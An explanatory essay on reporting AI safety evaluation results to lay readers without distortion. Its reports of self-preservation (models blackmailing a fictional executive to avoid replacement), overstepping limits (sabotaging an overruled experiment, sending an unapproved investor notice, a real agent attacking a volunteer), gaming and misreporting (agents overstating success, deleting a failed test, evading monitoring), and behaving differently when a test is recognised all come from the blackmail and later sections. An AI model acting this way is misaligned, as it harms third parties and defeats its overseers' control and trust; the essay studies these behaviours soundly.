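# Communicating AI safety metrics to lay audiences without distorting them

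## What an AI safety metric is and how it reaches the public

An AI safety metric is the number or grade that sums up a safety evaluation, which tests whether an AI model can do harm, tends to do harm, or does harm when someone tries to make it. AI developers, government bodies and independent evaluators run these tests and publish the full results in technical reports for specialists. Most other people see the results in a shorter form, such as a letter grade, a bar on a chart, a line in a summary or a headline. These lay readers, who include customers, voters, parents and most general reporters, have no training in AI evaluation or statistics.

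A result's meaning often changes when a report is shortened for the public. Some readers conclude that a model is safe when the test didn't show that, which exposes people to a danger they could have avoided. Others are alarmed by a result that has little bearing on the product on their phone, and they give up a useful tool or lose patience with the next warning, which may be real.

### What safety evaluations measure

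A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Testers set a task, such as answering virology questions or breaking into a practice computer network, and count how often the model succeeds. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a definition from philosophy, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at a task if it "tried". In a capability test, the tester prompts the model to try, so the score doesn't measure whether the model would attempt the task unasked.

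Propensity evaluations measure what a model tends to do. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) lists flattery of the user, deception and bias as typical subjects, and the widely reported tests in which models resorted to blackmail are also propensity evaluations. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety report on a single model, separates capability from propensity. One part gives the model's accuracy on questions about viruses and pathogens. Another tests whether the model contradicts things it learned in training, which the report treats as a lapse of honesty.

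The third kind measures how well a model's safeguards withstand attack. Testers try to "jailbreak" the model, that is, to trick or argue it out of its refusals. The usual metric is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. There is no settled category for these tests. *Safe for Whom?* puts them under capabilities, while the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a public summary of two years of government testing, gives safeguards their own heading. The separate heading is better for lay readers, because a model's skill at chemistry and its resistance to a fraudster are different things.

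A good score on one kind of metric cannot stand in for a score on another. In the Institute's December 2025 report, success rates on tests of self-replication, which check whether a model can copy itself onto other computers, rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The same report found no evidence yet of models attempting this spontaneously. A newspaper that printed only one of these findings would give its readers an incomplete picture. On safeguards, the Institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, but it still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Stronger safeguards don't reduce a model's underlying capability, so an attacker who gets past them can use all of it. An honest model may likewise answer a criminal's request honestly instead of refusing it.

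If a model really cannot do something, its tendencies and safeguards hardly matter for that harm, but a low capability score seldom proves that the model cannot do it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that the worst behaviour an assessment finds is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

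### From the test to the reader

An invented example shows how a metric's meaning can get distorted. In March an evaluator tests the fraud safeguards of a chatbot called Tern 3. Skilled testers take 50 requests for help with fraud and try ten methods of attack on each, for 500 attempts in total. They switch off the account monitoring that would normally catch repeat offenders. Tern 3 gives usable help in 60 attempts (12%), compared with 90 out of 500 (18%) for its predecessor, Tern 2. When the testers make the same 50 requests without using any of the attacks, Tern 3 helps with one.

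| Stage | What it contains | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 500 transcripts, each marked as a success or failure for the attacker | Nothing yet |
| Score | 12% | The conditions: skilled attackers, ten methods, monitoring off |
| Technical report | 12% of 500 attacks, with a range of 9% to 15%; 18% for Tern 2; 1 in 50 for plain requests; tested in March | Little, though the facts sit many pages apart |
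| Summary label | "Fraud safeguards: 12% failure rate" | The reference class and the uncertainty |
| Press release | "A third fewer safeguard failures than Tern 2, now down to 12%" | The comparison with plain requests |
| Headline, in June | "Tern chatbot helps fraudsters one time in eight" | The comparison with Tern 2, the version and the date |
| Reader | "One in eight of its answers is a scam" | The fact that anyone was attacking it |

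The numbers in this chain are all correct. Most of the distortion comes from the label, which omits the percentage's reference class, the set of things it is a percentage of. Readers can't tell that the 12% refers to 500 deliberate attacks, so they assume it refers to something familiar, such as answers, conversations or users. The label also omits the confidence interval of 9% to 15%, which shows how far chance in the sample could have moved the estimate. The headline doesn't mention that the figure is three months old, and by June the company may have fixed the weakness or introduced a new one.

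One test can produce false reassurance as well as false alarm. A second newspaper could take the same press release and print "New chatbot a third safer". Its readers would then trust a product that had just failed 60 times out of 500 on a single kind of misuse.

Evidence on how often real reports shift like this comes mainly from science news. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) compares findings from academic papers with the same findings in news stories and tweets, using about 800 pairs. People with degrees in the relevant fields judged each pair. In 49% of pairs the reported version was more general than the original, and in 60% the level of certainty had changed. Tweets generalized the claim in 67% of cases and news stories in 43%. Certainty changed in both directions, with 15% of the findings that papers stated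 as certain reported as uncertain and 13% going from uncertain to certain. The judges often disagreed, so the percentages are rough. The pairs also came from biology, medicine, psychology and computer science in general, so safety metrics may be distorted more or less often.

*Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022) found that journalists tend to tone down findings from a paper's abstract, but that findings from the limitations section are more prone to overstatement. This is a problem for safety metrics, because their conditions and caveats tend to appear in limitations sections.

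Sometimes the information is missing from the technical report itself, and a press officer can't pass on a range that the researchers never calculated. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of bias in AI hiring tools and found that 75% of the results came without any estimate of variability.

Readers also tell other people what they have read. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015) tracked messages about a risk as they passed from person to person. The messages gradually lost content, while the sense of danger they conveyed grew.

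### What readers decide, and what counts as distortion

Lay readers want AI safety metrics for different purposes. A parent may be deciding whether to let a child use a chatbot alone. A customer may be choosing between two products, or deciding whether to let one of them read private email. A small employer may be buying a tool to sort job applications, a choice that also affects the applicants. Voters decide which AI rules to support, and many of the politicians they elect have no more training in evaluation than they do. General reporters decide whether a result is news and which figure to put first, so when they misread a result, they pass the mistake on to their readers.

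Whether leaving out a fact does harm depends on the decision the reader is making. For the parent, the most useful result in the Tern 3 report is probably the one for plain requests. A bank worried about organised fraud cares more about the 12% and would want to know that the monitoring was off.

In *A new definition*, Britain's watchdog for official statistics, the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), addresses how accurate numbers can mislead. Its concern is descriptive statements that are otherwise accurate but that "the wider relevant statistical evidence would not support". For example, if interest rates fell from March to April but stayed higher than in January, saying "rates are falling" could mislead, even though it is correct that they fell from March to April.

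OSR chose this wording after rejecting two others. The first, from an early discussion, depended on the speaker's intention, which proved hard to establish and likely to start quarrels. A later version depended on what audiences would come to believe. OSR rejected that one partly because two audiences can accept the same fact and disagree about what should follow from it.

There is a good case for defining distortion of safety metrics by its effect on readers. The publisher of a metric can show readers a draft and ask what they took from it, whereas a regulator has to judge a politician's remark after it is made. Distortion here means a change in wording or form that leads readers to believe something the result does not support, or to miss something that would change their judgement. OSR's worry about values still applies, so the check should cover only facts, such as whether readers know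 what a 12% figure is a percentage of, and leave them to decide whether 12% is acceptable.

Five questions make the check concrete. After reading whatever version they were given, readers should be able to answer them, as they could for Tern 3 from the full report:

1. What did the evaluators test, and when? They tested whether Tern 3's safeguards against fraud held up under deliberate attack, in March.
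2. Out of how many? The attacks worked in 60 of 500 attempts.
3. Compared with what? Tern 2 gave way in 90 of 500, and Tern 3 helped with 1 of 50 plain requests.
4. How sure are they? Chance in the sample could put the rate anywhere from about 9% to 15%.
5. What does the result not show? It does not show how often fraudsters succeed with Tern 3 in ordinary use, or how it handles anything other than fraud.

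If readers of the label get these wrong and readers of the report get them right, the label has distorted the result, whatever its author intended. One warning sign listed in OSR's earlier paper *Misleadingness* is wording that implies a broader or narrower definition than the statistics have. Tern 3's "failure rate" is a clear example.

### Hazard and risk

The fifth question is the hardest to explain because it depends on the difference between hazard and risk, which everyday English blurs. A hazard is something that could cause harm. Risk takes in how likely the harm is in actual use and how bad it would be. *Bacon, sandwich ham and salami* (Patrick and Johnson, 2019), an explainer for the charity Cancer Research UK, illustrates the difference with banana skins and cars. Both definitely cause accidents, so a list of hazards would put them in the same category, though cars do far more damage.

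In October 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization (WHO), placed processed meat in Group 1, its category for things that cause cancer in humans, which also includes tobacco and asbestos. The groups are based on how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, not on how much cancer it causes. The Daily Mail confused the two when it told its readers that bacon, burgers and sausages were "as big a cancer threat as cigarettes".

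Full Fact's *Processed meat isn't as big a cause of cancer as smoking* (2015), a fact-check published the day after the announcement, gave the size of each risk. About 6 in every 100 people in Britain would normally get bowel cancer in their lifetime. If all 100 ate a bacon sandwich every day of their lives, the figure would be about 7. Smoking a pack of cigarettes a day raises the chance of lung cancer from around 1 in 100 to more than 20 in 100.

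The agency's press release (IARC, 2015) gave reporters much less to work with. It described the size of the effect only as an 18% increase for each 50 grams eaten daily, with no starting rate and no comparison with smoking, though it did quote an official who called the individual risk small. The distinction between hazard and risk appeared only in a separate document, linked at the bottom. *Processed Meats, Cancer, and Risk Communication* (2016), an unfinished article by a risk communication specialist, attributes the confusion to readers mixing up two questions, "How bad is it?" and "How sure are you?" The agency was very sure of the effect, but the effect was small. The article also accuses the agency of writing the release to be misunderstood. That accusation is harder to accept, because it rests on a close reading of the text and the Daily Mail's line ran four days before the release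 came out.

*Framing effects in risk communication messages* (Freudenstein, Croft and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a plain explanation helps, using the agency's earlier press release on mobile phones and cancer. One group read the original, and two others read versions with added text that presented the finding as either a hazard identification or a full risk assessment. The hazard text reduced the number of people who mistook the release for a risk assessment, but it didn't change how risky they thought phones were. Readers who took the finding for a hazard identification, whichever version they saw, did perceive less risk, but that may reflect what they understood beforehand. The distinction is difficult even for people who work with it. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a European review of research on food safety messages, cites a course for food industry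 professionals in which fewer than a third could correctly define both "hazard" and "risk" at the start.

Readers can easily make the same mistake with AI safety metrics. A capability score describes a hazard. When developers report that they could not rule out that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, as several did in 2025, they are describing their uncertainty, but many readers will take it as a measure of how bad the danger is. Estimating the risk also requires facts from outside the model. An explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a test may show a model can provide certain information without showing how easily people could find it elsewhere. It also cites a study of biological attack planning in which the participants' own expertise affected their success more than access to a language model did. To estimate the risk from Tern 3,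 someone would have to find out how many fraudsters try it, how much its help adds to what a web search already gives them, and how many of them the monitoring stops, none of which the March test measured.

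## Saying what was tested

A stress test is a test built to provoke bad behaviour. The rates it produces apply only to the conditions the testers set up, not to ordinary use. In May and June 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published stress tests in which AI models blackmailed a fictional colleague to avoid replacement. The best-known figure from these tests is 96%, but readers who saw it in a headline had little chance of working out what it was a percentage of.

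### How the blackmail tests worked

The first result appeared in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report of test results that Anthropic released with the model. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced the passage. The testers gave the model emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the switch was having an extramarital affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Even when the emails described the new system as more capable but with the same values, it did so in 84% of rollouts (complete runs) of that version of the scenario. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values.

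In June Anthropic published a fuller study of 16 models from several developers. Each model played "Alex", an AI agent that oversaw email at a fictional company and could send messages without human approval. In the main version, Alex's instructions were to serve American interests. The emails revealed that the company was switching to a global strategy, that an executive called Kyle would replace Alex later that day with a system that shared the new aims, and that Kyle was having an affair.

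The testers removed most of the other options. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors held the same views. The testers had also repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave.

Each model went through the main version 100 times. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96 runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta each in 80, and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, in 79. These are percentages of runs of a single story, not of users, emails or workplaces. Every run used the same prompt, so the results don't cover a range of tempting situations. Another thousand runs would make the estimated rates for this story more precise, but wouldn't show how the models behave in a different one.

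Small changes to the story moved the rates a long way:

| Model | Threat of replacement and conflict of goals | Threat of replacement only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta both score 80% in the first column, but without the conflict of goals, GPT-4.1 almost never resorted to blackmail, while Grok 3 Beta still did so in half the runs. A reader who sees only the 80% will think they behave alike. Instructions also changed the results. When the testers added a few plain rules, including one against using personal affairs as leverage, Claude Opus 4's rate in the main version fell from 96% to 37%. That is a large drop, but the model still broke a direct rule in more than a third of runs.

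### From the test to ordinary use

How often a model misbehaves in ordinary use depends on how often it meets a situation like the one in the test, as well as on what it does there:

rate in use = share of sessions in which the situation arises × share of those sessions in which the model misbehaves

The blackmail tests estimate only the second number, and only for one scenario. Suppose that one session in a million puts an email agent in Alex's position, and that the agent resorts to blackmail in 96% of those sessions. The rate of blackmail in use would then be about one in a million. If one session in 10,000 put the agent in that position, the rate would be about 96 in a million. The test result would be the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which rate is right. The 96% also may not apply in a real office, where an agent would usually have more options than Alex had.

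Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments and thought its exact scenarios unlikely to occur. It also expected the risk to grow as companies gave agents more work. Even a rate of one in a million would produce about 100 cases in 100 million sessions. Car crash tests are a useful comparison for lay readers, because a bad result matters to buyers even though it doesn't mean the car is likely to crash.

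Estimating how often a model misbehaves in use takes a different kind of study. OpenAI points out that traditional evaluations tend to use contexts in which trouble has already occurred, which makes the results less informative about how common the trouble is. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from the same company, describes replaying real conversations with a new model before its release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replays predicted the rate after release better than deliberately difficult prompts did in all 4 comparisons, and better than figures from earlier use in 8 of 11. These comparisons are few, but they check the predictions against what happened after release, which a stress test alone cannot do.

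Researchers can also count misbehaviour in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. Around 2% of sessions included severe cases of overstating success, and around 2% included severe cases of evading monitoring. One agent said it had converted a set of software tests after deleting one that it had failed to convert. A reader given only the percentages would worry far more about the 96%, which comes from a scenario that may never occur, than about the 2%, which counts things that agents did in people's actual projects. The 2% may be higher or lower for other users, because the sessions came from one public dataset and from the traffic of Transluce, the laboratory that did the study.

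### What the headlines kept

The system card's 84% reached the public within days. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* put "84% of rollouts" in its headline. The reference class is correct, but few lay readers know what a rollout is, and the headline gave none of the test's conditions. The Decoder's headline, *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*, reads like a report of a real event. The article made clear that these were test runs, and the engineer was a character in the emails.

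Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) made a less obvious change. In testing, Claude Opus 4 sent a threatening email without anybody asking it to, which is a result about what the model tends to do. The word "ability" turns this into a result about what the model can do, but any model that writes good English can compose a threatening email.

The June study brought a second round of coverage. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025), an article in Fortune, mentioned a condition in its headline, "when their goals or existence is threatened", but left out the fictional setting and the lack of other options. The body of the article supplied both, and quoted Anthropic's admission that the researchers had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". Someone who saw only the headline would have learned the highest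 rate in the study but only half of the conditions.

The article also wrongly described DeepSeek-R1's 79% as the lowest rate. Seven of the 16 models had lower rates, including OpenAI's GPT-4o at 15% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which did not resort to blackmail at all in the main version. Anthropic's presentation made the mistake easy to make because its first chart showed five models, all at 79% or above, with a pointer to the full chart much further down. A sentence under the first chart giving the range for all 16 models, from 0% to 96%, would probably have prevented the error.

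Some short accounts did mention the limits of the result. Fortune (2025) called the May test "fictional and highly contrived" while still treating the result as informative. Notebookcheck, a technology site, reported that such acts remained rare in ordinary contexts. Either point takes only a few words to make, so lack of space is a poor excuse for omitting it.

### "AI blackmails people" and "it was only role-play"

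The blackmail tests had no human victim. In the control version, where the model still had access to the compromising information but faced no threat and no conflict of goals, none of the 16 models attempted blackmail. Some readers wrongly conclude from the tests that AI models blackmail people. For example, a small business owner who stops using a chatbot to draft letters because of the 96% figure has misunderstood it.

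Others conclude that the result can be ignored because the models were only playing a part. The critics closest to this view have a serious argument. Edwards (2025), in *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?*, called the scenario nearly theatrical. Edwards argued that developers train models on decades of science fiction about rebellious machines, so a model given the opening of such a story will tend to continue it in the familiar way. Edwards also cited Andrew Deck of Nieman Lab, a journalism publication, who found critics describing Anthropic's safety disclosures as "spin" that made its new model look capable and the company look responsible. One of them, the classicist Joseph Howley, said the systems were "responding exactly as prompted".

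*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) makes a broader criticism, comparing research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers read too many human traits into their animals, relied on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. The June blackmail study avoids some of these faults, since it counted runs and included a control. It is weaker on theory, because Anthropic called its scenarios an early warning of harm by insiders but did not say which real situation the story of Alex and Kyle represents, or how a model would come to face it.

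The behaviour can still do harm. An agent that continues a familiar story while connected to a real email account will send a real email. Edwards argues that software can do damage without having intentions, and that tests of this kind are valuable because they can expose failures before release. Anthropic has since adopted much of the story explanation. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), the company now thinks the blackmail came mainly from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Anthropic treated this as a training fault and set about correcting it.

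Defenders of contrived tests argue that the tests are meant to show whether a behaviour can occur at all, and under what conditions. If a dangerous situation comes up once in a million sessions, testers who wait for it may not see it before customers do. This is a good reason to run such tests, but not to publish their rates without the conditions, because on this argument the conditions are most of the finding.

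People can check whether the behaviour depends on the original prompt. One critic of the scenario's realism rewrote it so that the staff were more professional and the replacement was an ordinary switch to another company's model. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in only 1 of 30 runs, but it accepted the switch without resistance in only about half. In others it leaked news of the affair to other employees, or invented technical problems to argue that the change was unsafe. The critic found this more alarming than the original result. The critic then deleted a line telling the model to analyse what its situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals, and the model did not resist in any of ten runs of one rewritten version. The original scenario still produced blackmail without that line. These quick experiments were too small to give reliable rates, but they count against both slogans,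 because the behaviour appeared outside Anthropic's script and in some versions depended on a single sentence in the prompt.

In at least one real case, an agent has also put pressure on a person. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes how a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected code that an autonomous agent had submitted. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to force a change of mind. This was not blackmail, because the agent had no secret to threaten anyone with. A single incident can't show how often agents do this, but it makes it harder to argue that such behavior is only role-play.

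### When the score falls to zero

Later Claude models score 0% on the blackmail test, down from 96% for Claude Opus 4. This is a real improvement, and a report that omits it would give readers an outdated picture of Anthropic's products. But a lay reader who sees only the zero may conclude that the models have become trustworthy in general.

The first difficulty is that Anthropic trained its models to correct this kind of behaviour. Ars Technica reports that the company found the best remedy might be additional training on synthetic stories in which an AI acts ethically. Such training could have taught the models how to behave under threat in general, or mainly how to handle scenes that resemble the test. Repeating the same test cannot show which explanation is right, just as a pupil's mark on a practised exam paper cannot show how well the pupil knows the subject.

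Publication adds to the problem because later models may have been trained on the scenarios or accounts of them. Anthropic released the code so that others could repeat the work, and journalists described the story at length. Models pick up behaviour from writing about AI safety. Edwards recounts that an early version of Claude Opus 4 absorbed details from a published paper on deceptive AI and began to imitate the deception it described.

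A zero can also depend on the exact wording of a prompt. Llama 4 Maverick's 0% in the June 2025 study rose to 12% after the testers made a small addition to the prompt. Even with the same wording, a model that never fails in a limited number of runs could have a true failure rate somewhat above zero.

The larger gap is in what the test covers. In 2026 Lynch and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for new failures in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, a model working as a research agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, but its managers overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. None of the Claude models hid anything, but several blocked or altered the work without permission and then told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6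 in 11 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2. Claude's zero on blackmail therefore does not mean that it never overrides the people in charge.

Another scenario produced the opposite failure, too much obedience. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing a company. It sent investors a notice with a payout figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, and later deleted a payment to the founder from a spreadsheet. In a similar run, the same model recognised the problem and refused to send the notice. A blackmail test measures whether a model turns against its employer, so it would not detect a model that helps its employer cheat someone else.

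The 2026 rates need the same care as the 96%. Lynch and colleagues searched deliberately for interesting failures and tailored some scenarios to particular models. They warn that 20 runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs in a model but too few to rank models. They also warn that a low rate may only mean that nobody found the version of the scenario that triggers the behaviour in that model.

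### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave well in a test because it has recognised the test. The June 2025 study includes an early measurement of this. The testers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment, and ran the scenario 500 times. In 324 runs it stated that it was in an evaluation, and it attempted blackmail in about 21 of them (6.5%). In 107 runs it stated that the situation was real, and it attempted blackmail in about 59 of them (55.1%). Anthropic warned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, so the comparison does not prove that recognising the test caused the difference. It is still a reason to ask, when a later model scores zero, whether the model behaves better or has become better at recognising a well-known test.

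The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports on a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Special training cut deceptive behaviour in two OpenAI models from around 13% to 0.4%. But the models often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this recognition itself lowered the rate, so part of the improvement may have occurred because the models knew they were in a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo adds that some of the training at least doubled the models' awareness of being tested. Training meant to make a model safer can therefore also make its scores harder to trust. OpenAI has since reported that reasoning about being tested also increased during training aimed purely at making models more capable.

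Apollo's statement on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, is a good example of how to publish a clean result. Apollo reported finding no serious misalignment in preliminary tests, but added that the result was not much evidence either way because the model had so often mentioned being in a test. A summary that left out this caveat would have made an inconclusive test look like a pass.

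Models can behave worse in a safety test than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models studied did worse in the tests. Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for made a large difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The gap was widest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. A model that misjudges what a test is about may therefore fail it for reasons that would not arise in real work.

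Not every model reacts this way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days and these figures cover a single task. Still, it suggests that a finding about one model's awareness may not hold for the next version.

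Publishers should avoid telling readers that a model "was faking", or that its real behaviour must be worse than its score. They can report how often the model mentioned a test and whether anyone checked if this affected its behaviour. A fair short account of the later blackmail scores would be: "Later Claude models made no blackmail threats in a test where Claude Opus 4 made them in 96 of 100 runs. Anthropic has trained its models to avoid this kind of behaviour. The test doesn't cover other misconduct, such as helping with fraud, and a model may act differently when it recognises a test."

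### Building a better sentence

The 96% figure needs similar treatment. To see what each piece of information adds, we can start with a bad sentence: "Claude blackmails people 96% of the time."

"Claude" is the name of a family of models, and the present tense makes an old result sound current. The first fix is to give the version, date and source: "In June 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people 96% of the time." Readers can then tell that the result may not apply to the model they use today.

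Readers still don't know what the percentage counts, and they will probably imagine real victims. The next version corrects both problems: "In June 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 sent blackmail threats in 96 of 100 runs of a fictional office scenario." The new wording, "sent blackmail threats", also describes what the model did while leaving open whether it wanted anything, which the critics and the company's researchers disagree about.

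This sentence could still describe an ordinary day in an invented office, so it also needs to state the conditions that made blackmail likely. Writers can leave out most of the set-up, including the affair, Kyle and the American interests. But readers would judge the result differently if they knew that the testers threatened the model with replacement and left it hardly any other way out. If there is room for only one condition, as in a headline, it should be this one: "Cornered in a staged test, AI models turned to blackmail."

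The last repair is to add the control result and the limit of the test. The control guards against false alarm, because it shows that the behaviour did not appear without provocation. The limit has to cover both mistakes, so it should state that the rate in ordinary use is unknown, without suggesting that it is zero. The finished sentence is long, but a lay reader can follow it without having seen the study:

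"In June 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 sent blackmail threats in 96 of 100 runs of a fictional office scenario. In the scenario, the model faced replacement and had almost no other way to avoid it. It sent no blackmail threats when the testers removed both the prospect of replacement and the conflict over its goals. The test does not measure how often the model would resort to blackmail in ordinary use."

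## Choosing between percentages, ratios and counts

A writer can report the same test result in several forms. In the invented fraud test, attackers got usable help from Tern 3 in 60 of 500 attempts and from Tern 2 in 90 of 500. The company could publish those counts, convert them to percentages (12% and 18%), or give Tern 3's improvement as an absolute difference (6 percentage points lower) or a ratio (a third lower). All of these are correct, but they affect readers differently. Most of the evidence on the differences comes from medicine, where patients choose treatments partly based on such numbers.

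### Percentages without a noun

Even a percentage as familiar as the chance of rain is often misunderstood. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what that forecast means. Meteorologists mean that when conditions are like today's, at least a little rain falls the next day in 3 cases out of 10. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers picked this meaning from a list of three, but between a fifth and a third of people in the European cities did. The most common answer in Europe was that it would rain for 30% of the time. Others thought it would rain in 30% of the region, and several people in New York and Berlin said that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain.

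Familiarity with such forecasts helped only a little. Dutch forecasters had published probabilities since 1975, yet most people in Amsterdam chose one of the other meanings. Begley, a science journalist, describes similar confusion in an American study of 450 college students. Its lead researcher said that about half of people understand such forecasts. The mistake seems to do little harm with rain, because people would take an umbrella at similar probabilities whichever meaning they chose, on average between 51% and 56%.

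The mistake matters more when the number is frightening. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who warned patients that Prozac, an antidepressant, gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. The psychiatrist meant that three to five of every ten patients would have a problem, and patients seemed more at ease when he explained it that way. This is one doctor's impression, not an experiment, but it suggests that people who aren't given a reference class supply one from their own lives. Readers could make the same mistake with Tern 3's "12% failure rate", whereas "12% of attacks" is just as short and much harder to misread.

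A percentage also doesn't show how many cases it is based on. In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported a "100% attack success rate" against DeepSeek-R1. Fortune (2025) gave both the figure and the number of prompts, which was 50. "All 50 attacks worked" is just as damning, and it shows readers that the test was small enough for one different result to move the rate by 2 percentage points.

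### Where counts work best

Counts help most when readers have to combine several rates. Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 involves attempted fraud, and that a company's monitoring system flags 90% of those conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, the system would flag 90 of the 100 that involve fraud and 999 of the 99,900 that don't. So only about 8% of the flagged conversations would involve fraud, though many people who saw just the rates would guess about 90%.

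The share of flagged conversations that involve fraud is easier to work out with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases as someone would observe them. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 involve fraud, and the system flags 90 of those. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 ordinary conversations. Of the 1,089 flagged conversations, 90, or about 8%, involve fraud.

Doctors face the same problem with screening tests. *Communicating study results to our patients* cites an experiment by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer in which only 1 of 24 physicians answered such a question correctly when given probabilities, compared with 16 of 24 when given natural frequencies. The Cochrane review *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, by Akl and others, pooled research up to 2007, covering 35 studies and 83 comparisons of formats. People understood natural frequencies better than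 percentages by 0.69 standard deviations, a fairly large effect.

Counts aren't always better than percentages. The studies behind the 0.69 all dealt with diagnostic or screening tests, and even there many people still get the answer wrong with counts. In a more recent trial with medical and psychology students, *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, 36% answered correctly with natural frequencies and 22% with a format based on odds. For a plain comparison of two rates, percentages are often easier because they put both on the same scale. Readers have to divide to compare "1 in 8" with "1 in 6", and some will think 1 in 8 is the larger risk because 8 is the larger number.

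### Ratios and absolute differences

The choice between a ratio and an absolute difference affects people's decisions more. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2009) reports an online trial in which 2,978 people imagined that they had high cholesterol and that a doctor had offered them statins. The pills would cost $50 a month and cut their ten-year risk of heart disease from 6% to about 4%. Each person saw these facts in one of six formats, assigned at random. Of those who read that the pills cut the risk by 30%, 74% chose to take them, compared with between 51% and 56% in the five groups that saw absolute formats.

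Before they saw the numbers, participants rated how much they would mind heart disease, the cost and the daily pill. The ratio made people more willing to take statins whatever their ratings, even if they cared little about the benefit. The participants were volunteers making a hypothetical choice. Nearly two-thirds had at least 17 years of education, so poor schooling is unlikely to explain the result.

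Readers don't seem to find ratios harder to follow than absolute differences. The Cochrane review by Akl and colleagues found almost no difference in understanding between relative and absolute reductions, but people perceived the relative ones as larger and found them more persuasive. Health professionals reacted much as consumers did. None of the review's comparisons measured what people went on to do. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed more than 100 studies, also found that relative differences influenced people more.

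A ratio can be persuasive because it leaves out the starting rate. "Twelve times as likely" fits all of these cases:

| Lower rate | Rate 12 times as high | Absolute difference | Extra failures per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 0.11 points | 110 |
| 0.5% | 6% | 5.5 points | 5,500 |
| 8% | 96% | 88 points | 88,000 |

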